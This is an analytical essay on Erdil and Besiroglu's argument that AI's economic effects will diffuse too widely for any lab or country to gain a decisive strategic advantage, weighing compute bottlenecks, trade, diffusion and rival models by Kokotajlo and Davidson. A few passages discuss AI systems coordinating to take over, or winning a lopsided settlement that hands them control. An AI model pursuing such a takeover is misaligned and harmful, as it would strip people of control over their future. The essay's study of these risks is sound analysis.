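# Erdil and Besiroglu's diffusion objection to a decisive strategic advantage from AI

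## What Erdil and Besiroglu claim, and what they concede

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder take over the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he asked whether the first project to build a machine far more intelligent than people might gain such a lead. In April 2025 two AI forecasters, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reasons to doubt it. They said AI will transform the world roughly as industrialization did, through many firms and countries at once. If they are right, it is hard to see how any one actor could get far enough ahead to dominate the rest.

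### Bostrom's claim

To have a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense, an actor must be able to achieve "complete world domination". A market monopoly or an ordinary military edge falls well short. Bostrom had earlier used the term "singleton", in *What is a Singleton?* (2005), for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. Both a world dictatorship and a democratic world republic would qualify. A decisive strategic advantage is a capacity, and a singleton may follow if the holder uses it. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and Bostrom thinks it may have had a decisive military advantage in those years, or been in a position to get one, but no singleton resulted.

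For Bostrom, whether a front-runner gets that far depends in large part on the speed of takeoff, the passage of AI from roughly human level to far beyond it. Rivals in strategic technologies have tended to trail the leader by a few months to a few years. (The Soviet Union took about four years to match the American fission bomb; the gap in human spaceflight was one month.) A lead of a few months lets the first project finish before the second has begun if takeoff lasts days or weeks, but hardly matters if takeoff lasts decades. At speeds in between, either outcome is possible, and Bostrom gives an example. Two projects each need a year to get from human level to strong superintelligence, and one starts six months before the other. Each progresses slowly for nine months until it reaches the "crossover", after which the AI contributes more to its own improvement than its makers and the rest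 of the world do. The remaining progress takes only three months. Although the two takeoffs overlap, the leader has a superintelligence in month 12, while the follower still depends mostly on human engineers and won't reach its crossover until month 15.

In a comment on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post about the chapter, the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who doubted the fast version, still agreed that very fast change could give someone a decisive advantage, especially if it took most of the world by surprise. He saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional if change was slower.

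The dispute is mostly about whether the takeoff would be local or diffuse. In a local takeoff, capability rises fast inside one project and the rest of the world falls behind. In a diffuse takeoff, capability and output also rise fast, but many firms and countries share the rise. The usual explanation of how a local takeoff might happen is a software-only singularity, in which AI systems do the research that improves AI software, the better systems do that research faster, and progress accelerates while the stock of computing hardware stays roughly fixed. This could happen inside one company because it doesn't require building factories.

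Explosive growth, which people often confuse with the singularity, means economic growth of about 30% a year or more. At 30%, an economy doubles in a little over two and a half years, compared with about 23 years at 3%. Erdil and Besiroglu expect explosive growth but doubt the software-only singularity, and most of what sets their position apart comes from combining these two views.

### The conversation

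Erdil and Besiroglu had both worked at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI and the computing power behind it, which Besiroglu co-founded. With Matthew Barnett they then founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. The podcast episode, *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025), appeared on 17 April, the date on the company's launch statement. In that statement, *Mechanize, Inc*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) wrote that they were betting on most of AI's value coming from ordinary labor tasks rather than from "geniuses in a data center". Their business plan was therefore based on the view that Erdil and Besiroglu defended on the podcast. Patel disclosed in his introduction to the episode that he had also invested in Mechanize.

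Patel had recently interviewed the blogger Scott Alexander and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who find a software-only singularity much more plausible. Alexander concluded in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that true superintelligence, if possible, would be a decisive strategic advantage in the same sense as nuclear weapons, and that whoever gets it first will have a strong incentive to use it, perhaps for a bloodless regime change abroad.

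Besiroglu stated the opposite view most clearly about two hours and nineteen minutes into the conversation, when he told Patel that the transition "happens very diffusely by way of many, many organizations and companies", and that economic forces will shape those organizations' actions more than the idiosyncratic preferences of particular labs will. They were discussing how much leverage anyone alive today has over the long-run future, not conquest. Nobody in the conversation uses Bostrom's phrase "decisive strategic advantage", so a reader has to assemble any objection to Bostrom from remarks scattered over three hours.

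Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), the founders of Mechanize, later put the part about economic forces more bluntly in *The future of AI is already written*. They argued that agents able to replace human workers entirely will inevitably arrive because they are so useful, and that the only real choice is whether to hasten them or wait for someone else to build them. Even if this is true, it doesn't settle Bostrom's question, because the atomic bomb may also have been inevitable, and the United States was still the only country to have it for four years.

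### The argument in four premises

Put together, the objection runs roughly as follows.

1. AI gives its owner power by way of economic output and new technology, and these need many complementary inputs, meaning inputs that each limit what more of the others can achieve.
2. Many different owners hold those inputs, and trading with them is cheaper than rebuilding what they have.
3. The gains therefore spread before anyone is far ahead.
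4. The lead that remains is too small to overpower a rival.

From which it follows that no single lab or country gains a decisive strategic advantage.

Erdil and Besiroglu focus mostly on complementary inputs. Besiroglu thinks "intelligence explosion" is about as helpful a label as "horsepower explosion" would be for the Industrial Revolution, when farming, transport, law and finance all changed together.

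Erdil and Besiroglu made their claim about trade when Patel pressed them on why someone with advanced AI could not go to the desert and build a Shenzhen of robot factories that build more robot factories. Erdil found this much more plausible than a software-only singularity, but still unlikely. He said that chipmaking depends on materials from all over the world, and that today's models learned from internet text that the entire economy had accumulated over about thirty years. He granted that a self-sustaining loop of AI and industry could in principle be much smaller than the world economy, though probably not as small as one city in the desert. But he objected that building it that way would be inefficient, and Besiroglu called it "much more efficient" for AI to use existing markets and supply chains than to set up on some island. This argument about cost should matter a lot to a company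 that wants to make money, and less to a government that believes it is in an arms race and will pay extra to be self-sufficient.

Erdil and Besiroglu give much less support for the step from trade to the spread of AI's gains. A firm can sell what its AI makes to the entire world and still keep the AI to itself. Besiroglu mostly presents diffusion as what he expects to happen, using the Industrial Revolution as his model. Erdil says that almost the entire world "eventually" adopted the Industrial Revolution's norms and culture. He discusses the size of the remaining lead only when Patel asks about a war with China, where he suggests, with several hedges, that even old missiles might deter an attacker who is a year ahead.

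The argument can hold despite some weakness in these last two points. If gains spread within weeks, it hardly matters how much advantage a long lead would give, because nobody will have one. If nuclear deterrence holds against almost any technology, a lead of several years might be harmless too. The bad case for Erdil and Besiroglu is that gains spread slowly and a moderate lead is enough to disarm a rival.

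### What they concede

Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI to eventually bring economic growth that is extremely fast by ordinary economic standards, though their timelines can make them look like AI skeptics. In April 2025, Erdil guessed that an AI able to do literally everything a remote worker can do would arrive around 2045, and Besiroglu put it somewhat earlier. Besiroglu gave Patel a rough calculation of the growth that could follow. An H100, the Nvidia chip then standard for AI work, performs very roughly as many operations per second as some estimates give for the human brain, about 10^15. It cost around $30,000. If it could run software as good as the brain's, it could earn a human wage of $50,000 to $100,000 a year. On those figures the chip would earn back its price in four to seven months, and Besiroglu concludes that the economy might double in on the order of a year.

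This concession weakens their objection somewhat, because a lead of fixed length gives a larger advantage when everyone grows faster. A one-year lead means an economy 3% larger at 3% annual growth, 30% larger at 30%, and twice as large if output doubles every year. Patel at one point imagined a desert robot economy growing at 10,000% a year, where a one-year lead would mean an economy about a hundred times larger. Erdil and Besiroglu don't expect growth anywhere near that rate, but under their own forecast a year's lead would still matter far more than it did in the nineteenth century.

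They also accept that AI will become superhuman. Besiroglu told Patel he expects systems to be as far ahead of people across a broad range of abilities as the best Go programs are ahead of human players. But he doesn't find "superintelligence" useful for predicting what happens to the world, since a system could be better than people at everything and still be too slow or expensive to change much. Erdil agreed that a million copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would raise growth much more than a million ordinary people would.

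The largest concession is Erdil's statement that AI systems could probably take over if they all somehow coordinated on that goal. He expected them eventually to drive most of the economy, but he doubted that they would try to take over. He compared their position to that of the United States, which could invade Guatemala but doesn't because it has little to gain. In his view, AI systems would have developed under existing rules, would lose a lot by breaking them, and would by then be receiving almost all the income anyway. He was also unsure that "all AIs" is a natural side in a conflict, any more than "all young people" is, and he saw no sign of such ambitions in the behavior of the models of the day.

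Patel was not persuaded. He said the East India Company could have kept trading with the Mughals but took over instead. Hernán Cortés had to interrupt his conquest to fight a Spanish force sent to arrest him, yet the divided Spanish still defeated the people of the Americas. AIs, many of them copies of one another, might find it easier to coordinate than the Spanish did. Besiroglu answered that war is wasteful and that the parties would more likely negotiate a settlement. Patel replied that people might accept a settlement on meager terms because they were outmatched. This seems right, and such a settlement could still hand control to the AIs.

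Diffusion doesn't protect against this here, because the more widely firms and governments deploy AI, the more of the economy AI systems run. Erdil and Besiroglu answer this worry with claims about what AIs will want and what would be lost in a conflict. Those claims could be false even if all four premises about inputs, trade and leads were true.

### A lab or a country

The objection is strongest when applied to a single company. An AI lab buys nearly everything it needs from others, including its chips and electricity, and its customers could switch to a competitor. If AI's power comes through the whole economy, a lab has no obvious way to gain that power alone.

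A large country is in a different position because it already has many of the complementary inputs within its borders. Erdil told Patel that some countries will adopt AI sooner and grow much faster than others, depending on regulation. He also thought that the United States could have explosive growth by itself even if it could not get the rest of the world to adopt AI. This considerably weakens the premise about trade. The case against a fast-growing country dominating others then rests mainly on the claim that its lead would be too small to use, which Erdil defended in a few hedged sentences.

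The two cases may also be hard to separate. Bostrom expected governments to nationalize any project on their territory that looked close to takeoff. If they did, a leading lab's advantage would pass to a state, which has an army and can forbid exports.

A software-only singularity is one way a lab might do without the rest of the economy, at least for a while. In a 2014 comment under KatjaGrace's post, Christiano wrote that if the capacity to do AI research suddenly became most of what counted, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%. Erdil conceded to Patel that in such a world one person's idiosyncratic preferences could matter more. When Patel asked how likely a software-only singularity would be if human-level AI arrived as early as 2027, Besiroglu said "quite high", because AI that came so soon, with so little extra computing power, must have come from rapid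 progress in software. Besiroglu's confidence that no lab will dominate therefore depends a good deal on AI taking longer than that, and on the need for hardware and experiments slowing research when it arrives.

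## Why they think AI progress needs the whole economy

Besiroglu doesn't dispute that horsepower grew very fast during the Industrial Revolution. He told Patel that he objects to the name "horsepower explosion" because power was only one of many things that changed at once. He expects very smart AI systems to be one part of a similarly broad change.

Erdil gave the example of the light bulb, which relies on the simple idea that things glow when they get hot enough. Edison had to try many filaments to find one that lasted and turned more of its energy into light instead of heat. When he had a working bulb, around 1880, American homes had no electricity, so he had to build power plants and run lines to the houses before anyone could use it. Besiroglu added that nobody twenty years ago had a sketch of the 2025 solar panel, because the design came out of a long back-and-forth between having ideas,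 building panels and learning from production.

Complementary inputs clearly mattered in these cases. But in Erdil's account, Edison built the power plants and the lines as well as the bulb, so the example better supports the premise that new technology needs many inputs than the premise that trading for them is cheaper than building them.

### Research on a fixed stock of chips

A lab might avoid all this if AI first improves AI itself. In Patel's version of the software-only singularity, AIs working as researchers find ways to run AI with less computing power, so the same chips can run more of these researchers. Besiroglu said the logic seemed fine, but he had two reasons to doubt that it leads to runaway progress.

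One is diminishing returns, since researchers find the easy improvements first. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill 2025, Epoch AI) explains the standard measure, r, which is the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when research effort doubles. If r is 2, efficiency quadruples, so the same chips can run four times as many AI researchers and the next round goes faster. If r is below 1, each round adds less than the one before and the process fizzles out. The paper's estimates for computer vision, game-playing AI and language models lie on both sides of 1, with wide margins of error. Besiroglu called such estimates "a bit ambiguous", even on the assumption that thinking is the only input.

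His other reason is that research takes computing power ("compute") as well as thinking, because researchers have to test ideas by training models. Besiroglu pointed out that ordinary software has improved by roughly 30% a year, about as fast as hardware, and that progress in AI software sped up in the deep learning era, just when labs began to scale up their compute. Labs with many chips have produced most of the important innovations, and several, including the transformer (the design behind today's language models), were ways to make better use of large amounts of compute.

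Patel didn't accept that this correlation showed causation. Among the leading companies, he said, labs with less compute and a clearer vision had repeatedly overtaken richer ones, as OpenAI did with Google DeepMind. Erdil answered that either compute or vision can be the bottleneck. A lab that wastes its chips will fall behind, but so will one with too few, just as an army of 100 won't get far even under an excellent general. Erdil is right, but this also means the history of which lab beat which is weak evidence of how tight the compute bottleneck is.

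### How far thinking can replace experiments

Economists describe the tightness of a bottleneck with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. The usual formula, with equal weights on the two inputs, is

Y = [½C^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here Y is the pace of research, C is compute and L is research labor, and all three equal 1 today. Suppose AI raises research labor 1,000-fold while compute stays fixed. At an elasticity of 1, the formula reduces to √(C × L), so research speeds up by the square root of 1,000, or about 32-fold. At an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes 2 ÷ (1/C + 1/L), so research speeds up by 2 ÷ 1.001, or just under 2-fold. In that case, no amount of additional research labor could more than double the pace.

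| Elasticity (σ) | Speed-up from 1,000 times the labor | Limit with unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 32 | none |
| 2.58 | 330 | none |

Most of the dispute over a software-only singularity depends on this elasticity, and nobody knows its value for AI research. Epoch AI had borrowed 0.7 from a study of American manufacturing. Tom Davidson objected to such borrowing in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He wrote that economists typically estimate these elasticities from cases where the ratio of labor to capital varies about twofold, and that applying them to a change of many orders of magnitude is "truly heroic". He also objected that the estimates measure the effect of adding workers, but not of making them smarter or faster. And it seems implausible to him that, as the estimates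 imply, unlimited superintelligent researchers would speed up AI software progress by less than a factor of ten.

Davidson guesses that the elasticity is between about 0.83 and 1, in which case the bottleneck hardly matters at first but later matters a great deal. He put a 10–40% chance on a software explosion, defined as effective training compute growing at least 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware. That may not be far from what Erdil and Besiroglu believe, and Davidson says he isn't sure he disagrees with Epoch's overall conclusion.

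Patel said that Kokotajlo had surveyed AI researchers, who expected to make about a third of their usual progress with a thirtieth of their compute. He probably meant the figures in Kokotajlo and Lifland's *Takeoff Forecast* (2025), which are weaker than he described. In an informal Slack poll, six AI safety researchers guessed how fast they would work with a tenth of their compute. The median guess was 60% of normal speed, and the range was 20% to 100%. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered the figure to 40% because they assumed that researchers at the leading labs depend more on compute, then extrapolated to about 22% for a thirtieth of the compute.

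Even the lower figure, 22%, would count against Erdil and Besiroglu's argument if it were reliable. In the formula above, cutting compute to a thirtieth leaves 18% of normal progress at an elasticity of 1, 10% at 0.7 and 6% at 0.5. So 22% implies an elasticity slightly above 1, where there is no hard ceiling.

Erdil answered that no one has seen what happens when an entire industry has thirty times less compute. A researcher who loses most of their chips still learns from everyone who kept theirs. Besiroglu said some labs give different pre-training teams different amounts of compute and staff, and he would love to see the results, though he doubted the differences were large enough to settle much. This seems to me the weakest kind of evidence for either side to build on, since one side has six guesses and the other has only the objection that they are guesses about the wrong thing.

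Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers from the labs' behavior. They gathered 27 yearly observations of wages, headcounts and compute prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became far cheaper relative to researchers, and the labs used far more of it per employee. On this basis they estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean the two inputs are easy to swap.

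Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a lab can run at close to the size of its largest models. Each of those experiments required more compute as the models grew, and their estimate of the elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

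Neither estimate is robust. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they relied on one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every lab and year. As they admit, this practically assumes that the number of frontier experiments never changed, but the second estimate requires measuring how that number changed. The first estimate drops from 2.58 to 0.89, crossing 1, when they calculate compute prices differently.

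Which version is closer to the truth depends on whether labs can learn what they need from small experiments. Patel had suggested to Besiroglu that as software improves, an experiment of a given size needs less compute, so a lab can run more of them on the same chips. Forethought adds that training runs have grown much faster than the world's stock of AI compute, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago, yet algorithms kept improving. But *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that some improvements bring large gains only at scale. The transformer helps a lot at high training compute and relatively little at low compute, so a lab confined to small experiments might have underrated it.

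An elasticity of 1 might not be enough for an explosion either. Ho and Whitfill estimate from labs' spending that compute should get a weight of about two-thirds rather than a half. With that weight, 1,000 times the labor speeds up research only 10-fold, and the returns to adding researchers alone fall to a third of the original estimates, so all of them are below the threshold of 1. Ho and Whitfill would prefer experiments to more calculations of this kind. One example would be to give researchers randomly assigned compute budgets and see how much each discovers.

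*TasteVal* (2026) compared AI systems with human experts on research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run, and found that better taste gets more progress out of each unit of experimental compute. In the formula, this effectively raises C as well as L, so the ceiling in the table no longer holds. When *TasteVal* put its measurements into a forecasting model from Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, the share of simulations in which improvements in taste alone make progress accelerate rose from 51% to 88%. The result depends on that model's other assumptions, but it directly challenges the idea that a fixed stock of chips limits researchers to a fixed number of useful experiments.

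Even with a tight bottleneck, a leading lab could still pull further ahead. At an elasticity of 0.7, a lab with 1,000 times the research labor would work about 4.5 times as fast. If it worked at that speed for six months before its rivals could, it would make more than two years' worth of progress at the old pace. That is far short of a singularity, but Bostrom's question is about leads, and a two-year lead might be enough for a decisive strategic advantage.

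### Shenzhen in the desert

Erdil and Besiroglu forecast explosive growth despite bottlenecks because they expect broad automation to increase AI labor, factories, chips and data together. In a software-only singularity, they argue, hardware would lag. Erdil therefore took Patel's scenario of a Shenzhen in the desert more seriously than a software-only singularity. He said the case for the feedback loop "gets a lot stronger" once hardware grows too, and stronger still with data from real-world use.

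Erdil still thought the loop would run through the wider economy, partly because of the data that wide deployment provides. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better, and he expects AI companies to keep learning from such feedback, which a city in the desert wouldn't provide. He suspects that people picture narrow build-outs because they expect regulation to block broad ones. He also suspects that they base this expectation on housing, nuclear power and supersonic flight, where the gains from deregulation are much smaller than those AI could offer.

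When Erdil concedes that the loop could be much smaller than the world economy, he is talking about the smallest build-out that could keep it going. His prediction that AI will grow through existing markets is about the most efficient build-out.

But someone who wanted power might not choose efficiency. Erdil came close to addressing this when Patel asked about countries that had to make more bombers without enough aluminum. Erdil said you can build aircraft from worse metals, but they burn more fuel and cost more. He thought labor and capital were much harder to substitute. However, a state with capable AI would have plenty of labor to devote to self-sufficiency.

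The best reply on Erdil's behalf is that an inefficient economy grows more slowly and so falls behind its rivals. Suppose an economy that trades doubles every year and a self-sufficient one doubles every eighteen months. After six years the first has grown 64-fold and the second 16-fold, so the country that cut itself off to get ahead is now a quarter the size of a rival that started out equal. This should deter anyone from cutting themselves off early. It does much less to deter an actor who trades with everyone until it has the factories it needs and only then cuts itself off, and the efficiency argument doesn't rule that out.

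### Their forecasts in late 2026

Erdil's guess of 2045 for the full automation of remote work came from a method that Besiroglu explained to Patel. By Besiroglu's count, AI had gained perhaps three big abilities in about ten years: playing complex games, using language, and reasoning abstractly with code and mathematics. Each had taken roughly a thousandfold increase in compute. He thought compute could grow perhaps another 1,000- to 10,000-fold before AI took up a sizable share of world output, and AI still lacked several abilities, such as staying coherent over long tasks.

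Erdil also said he had never seen a reasoning model produce a mathematical concept that was even slightly interesting to a mathematician. That claim would be hard to make now. "A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT" (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that in October a model at Anthropic, working without human input, found the core of an algorithm that refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem" (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that in November one of the company's mathematicians released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with its AI, Claude.

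Erdil would probably not move his date to next year because of this. In an earlier Epoch AI podcast with Barnett, he said he had already cut his estimate for remote work from 40 years in late 2023 to about 30. He also said he had been too pessimistic about both mathematics and the labs' revenue. Erdil and Barnett treated revenue as the better guide to economic impact, and Erdil called mathematics one input to a process with probably hundreds of bottlenecks. A revised forecast from 2026 by either Erdil or Besiroglu is hard to find.

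The mathematics matters more for the software-only singularity, which requires AI to do research but not every remote job. It shows that AI can have the kind of original ideas Erdil thought were missing, but not that ideas can replace experiments, because a proof can be checked without a large training run and a new training method can't.

Besiroglu had rated a software-only singularity as quite likely if human-level AI arrived by 2027, because that AI would have been developed with little extra compute. Even forecasters with short timelines mostly expect human-level AI after 2027. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved one of his median dates from late 2029 to mid 2028. The date is for AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. The project moved its timelines slightly earlier again in its next update.

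The reasoning behind Besiroglu's answer has held up better than the date, 2045. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier" (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. Kaplan says Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10^26 operations. If so, counting one big ability per thousandfold increase in compute is a poor way to estimate the date.

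Yet Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible, because a lab can train its final model with little compute after using a lot on the experiments that showed how to do it. On the podcast, Erdil had likewise attributed a lot of software progress to having more chips to experiment with. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also gives a reason to be cautious about the word "algorithmic", because much of the measured gain may come from better data and from a handful of innovations that work best at large scale.

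This kind of compute bottleneck would slow a software-only singularity, but it wouldn't necessarily spread power more widely. Besiroglu's evidence for the bottleneck was that important innovations come mostly from the labs with the most chips. If a few companies hold much of the compute, the bottleneck can slow them all and still leave everyone else far behind.

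## Whether a leader could keep its gains from spreading

If a German carmaker pays an American lab for access to its best AI, the carmaker can use the AI but doesn't learn how to build one, and the lab can cut it off at any time. The lab may also end up with most of the extra profit. Erdil and Besiroglu's third premise, that AI's gains spread before anyone is far ahead, could therefore hold for the use of AI but not for the know-how to build it or the ownership of what it produces.

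Widespread use of a leading lab's AI isn't enough for Erdil and Besiroglu's objection. A lab whose AI ran factories all over the world would gain power from that, at least until someone else could build something comparable.

### Use, know-how and ownership

Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled. Some companies also publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download and run the models. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, distinguishes these open-weight models from open-source ones, whose makers also release the training data and code needed to reproduce them. Mozilla (2026), in *The State of Open Source AI*, found that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires. A country that downloads an open-weight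 model has an AI that nobody else can switch off, but only some of the knowledge it would need to train a better one.

Who gets the gains depends a lot on competition between AI companies. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson imagines American AI telling German workers how to build robots with German machines. Even though the factories are in Germany, an American company with the only good AI can charge monopoly prices and take most of the gains. If several companies compete to sell AI, the German firms might keep most of them.

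### The industrial precedent

Erdil told Patel that Britain and the Netherlands were the first countries to grow rapidly in the Industrial Revolution, and that others, even in Europe, had to catch up because their cultures or governments delayed the new technologies. He expects the same pattern with AI, with growth differing mostly along regulatory borders.

Patel asked whether this contradicts the claim that AI needs the whole world economy. Besiroglu answered that countries can trade without being alike, as the United States and China do. Patel then asked what would happen if the United States disliked the explosive growth of the United Arab Emirates and imposed an embargo. Besiroglu thought an embargo was plausible once countries had seen from that growth how powerful AI is. He added that other countries would then have a reason to copy the Emirates' way of governing.

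His answer works better for the Emirates than for the United States. A small country that depends on imports can't get far ahead if its suppliers can stop it with an embargo. But the United States would be the one imposing the embargo in Patel's example, and a large country that leads in AI could also use embargoes to keep others from catching up.

The industrial precedent also looks less reassuring from outside Europe. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* is named after the period when industrializing nations pulled ahead of the rest of the world, and it discusses whether AI might cause a second divergence. Some technologies still haven't spread everywhere. Patel quoted the economist Tyler Cowen's remark that most of sub-Saharan Africa lacks reliable clean water, although the intelligence needed to provide it isn't scarce. When Patel suggested simply bringing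 in better management, Erdil said "No we can't." He and Besiroglu took Cowen's point as support for their view that intelligence isn't the bottleneck, but it is also evidence that a useful technology can take a very long time to reach everyone.

Britain's share of world output rose from 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900, according to figures in Davidson's essay. Some of that rise probably had other causes than the Industrial Revolution, which began more than two centuries after 1500. Even at 8%, Britain produced far less than the rest of the world combined. The industrial powers divided much of the world among themselves, but there were always several of them, and they limited each other's power. The precedent therefore supports Erdil and Besiroglu's objection if the concern is domination by one country, but counts against it if the concern is domination by a few.

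### Kokotajlo's earlier answer

Kokotajlo responded to an almost identical objection years before the podcast, in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). His paraphrase of the objection also included the premises that sudden jumps in technology are rare and that no project can out-innovate the rest of the world. He granted for the sake of argument that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He still thought there was at least a 30% chance that a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage.

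He began with military history. Iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and he thought Germany in 1939 could probably have beaten the whole world of 1910. So a lead of about thirty years would have been decisive on several occasions. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, thirty years' worth takes between three years and about four months, and technology companies often have leads of that size.

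Kokotajlo then argued that a project could keep such a lead, because leaks and spying would still happen at a human pace. For example, the Soviet Union built an atomic bomb four years after the United States, despite having spies inside the Manhattan Project. He noted that England had tried and failed to keep its industrial technology from leaving the country, but he thought an entire economy leaks much more than one AI project does.

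Paul Christiano objected that a project which hoards its inventions still needs chips, energy and other people's inventions, so projects that trade would progress radically faster. Erdil and Besiroglu later made a similar argument. But Christiano agreed that a major world power, unlike a company, might pull ahead and eventually win a war easily.

A few months later Kokotajlo withdrew the argument after realizing that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. He gave the example of two identical cars accelerating onto a highway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the gap in time stays at three seconds. If most of the acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars equally, as public research speeds up every project, the gap in time shrinks. Keeping a three-year lead while everyone speeds up tenfold is therefore about as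 hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years in the twentieth century. Kokotajlo still believed that a short lead could be decisive, but he gave up his reason for thinking that a leader would probably keep one.

### Davidson's model

Davidson asked whether a country could outgrow the rest of the world without attacking anyone. His starting point is superexponential growth, in which the percentage rate of growth itself keeps rising. This could happen if AI lets an economy turn output into more AI workers and robots, which then produce more output. Leaving out trade and copying, he gives each country the same equation:

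Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is the country's starting output and t is time. The country's growth rate at any moment is k times its output, so bigger economies grow faster. If k = 0.1 and the leader and follower start with outputs of 2 and 1, the leader at first grows at 20% per unit of time and the follower at 10%.

| Time | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
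| 2 | 3.3 | 1.25 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 1.4 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 10.0 | 1.7 | 6.0 |
| 4.5 | 20.0 | 1.8 | 11.0 |

The formula gives the leader infinite output at time 5, which is impossible, so it can only describe growth before technology nears its limits. The follower reaches the leader's starting output of 2 at time 5 and stays five units of time behind from then on. As with Kokotajlo's cars, the gap in output grows even though the lead in time does not. In Davidson's more realistic case, a country that is 50% richer than another is about 14 years ahead at 3% growth. If output eventually doubles every two years, a 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, which makes the leader's economy 128 times as large as the follower's.

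Trade is the first thing the equation leaves out. If countries trade freely, the economy that matters is the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the countries that produce the rest could trade among themselves and outgrow it. To outgrow the rest of the world, a country or bloc has to start with more than half of world output. Davidson thinks AI could raise the United States above that level. If its output relative to everyone else's rose eightfold, as Britain's share did, its share would be a little over 70%. The comparison seems generous, because Britain started at 1% and could grow by selling to the other 99%, a larger foreign market than a country starting at 25% would have.

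Davidson also says that the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output. His figures for the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia add up to 50.5%, so without Australia the bloc would not have a majority before any growth from AI. Members might also worry that if 51 equal partners out of 100 can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the other 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together.

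No country is self-sufficient. America would have to rediscover everything known to ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, before it could produce more chips. Davidson answers that a leader could accept the loss of trade, because an economy that doubles every year soon recovers. He supposes that cutting off trade would reduce every country's output to a third, so a country that had more than half of world output would still have more than half. But the losses might not be equal. If the leader started with 60% of world output and its output fell to a third, while the rest of the world's output only halved, the two would end up the same size. Gradual decoupling, which Davidson finds especially plausible, would reduce this risk.

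Davidson takes copying more seriously. When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, even the published graph of how performance rose with computing time made similar systems much easier to reproduce. Rivals can also train their models on the answers of any AI they can pay to use, and they can take apart a robot or a chip. To stop this, the American government would have to block many profitable sales by competing companies. He doubts that the United States is coordinated enough to do so, unless a small group seized power or the country and its allies set out to exclude authoritarian states.

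Existing controls on chip exports to China are a small version of the second case. The evidence on them is mixed. Stewart mentions trade data suggesting that smugglers moved about $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia despite the controls, but also research finding that China is more exposed than the United States to disruptions in the chip supply chain.

Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only with a concerted effort to prevent diffusion. He says he is least sure of this part. His conclusion is weaker than Erdil and Besiroglu's third premise because it treats diffusion as the default but allows that a determined government could prevent it.

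Davidson gives a single company lower odds. It would need a monopoly on the best AI, and then more physical capital than everyone else before a rival caught up. The world has about $400 trillion of productive capital. A company that acquired $1 trillion of it and had nine months left would have to double its factories and robots every month, since nine doublings would bring the total to $512 trillion. Davidson expected a doubling time of about a year soon after human-level AI. He later decided that the starting point should be after a software-only singularity, when the AI would be much better. He then found the scenario more plausible, but would still bet against it.

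### Keeping the best AI in-house

Kokotajlo replied to Davidson in the comments that copying would be too slow to matter. If AI makes one country's progress 100 times faster, human engineers elsewhere will still take months to take apart a new product and work out how to make it, and by then it will be obsolete. He also expected leaks to fall sharply once AIs do the research, because no human, including a spy, would have a job that gave access to the important secrets. He thought the leader would keep its best AI for itself and sell its second best, which would still be far better than anyone else's.

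Davidson asked why AI would speed up invention more than copying, since someone copying an invention starts with extra clues. He was assuming that Germany would have powerful AI too, its own or someone else's, whereas Kokotajlo was assuming that for some months only the leader would. Davidson then conceded that after a very fast software-only singularity, a six-month lead might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, who also think faster and better, so Germany might well fail to catch up using AI that far behind. But he expected the singularity to fizzle out, after which others would get AI about as good as the leader's. If building up robots and factories takes many more years, they would have time to recover.

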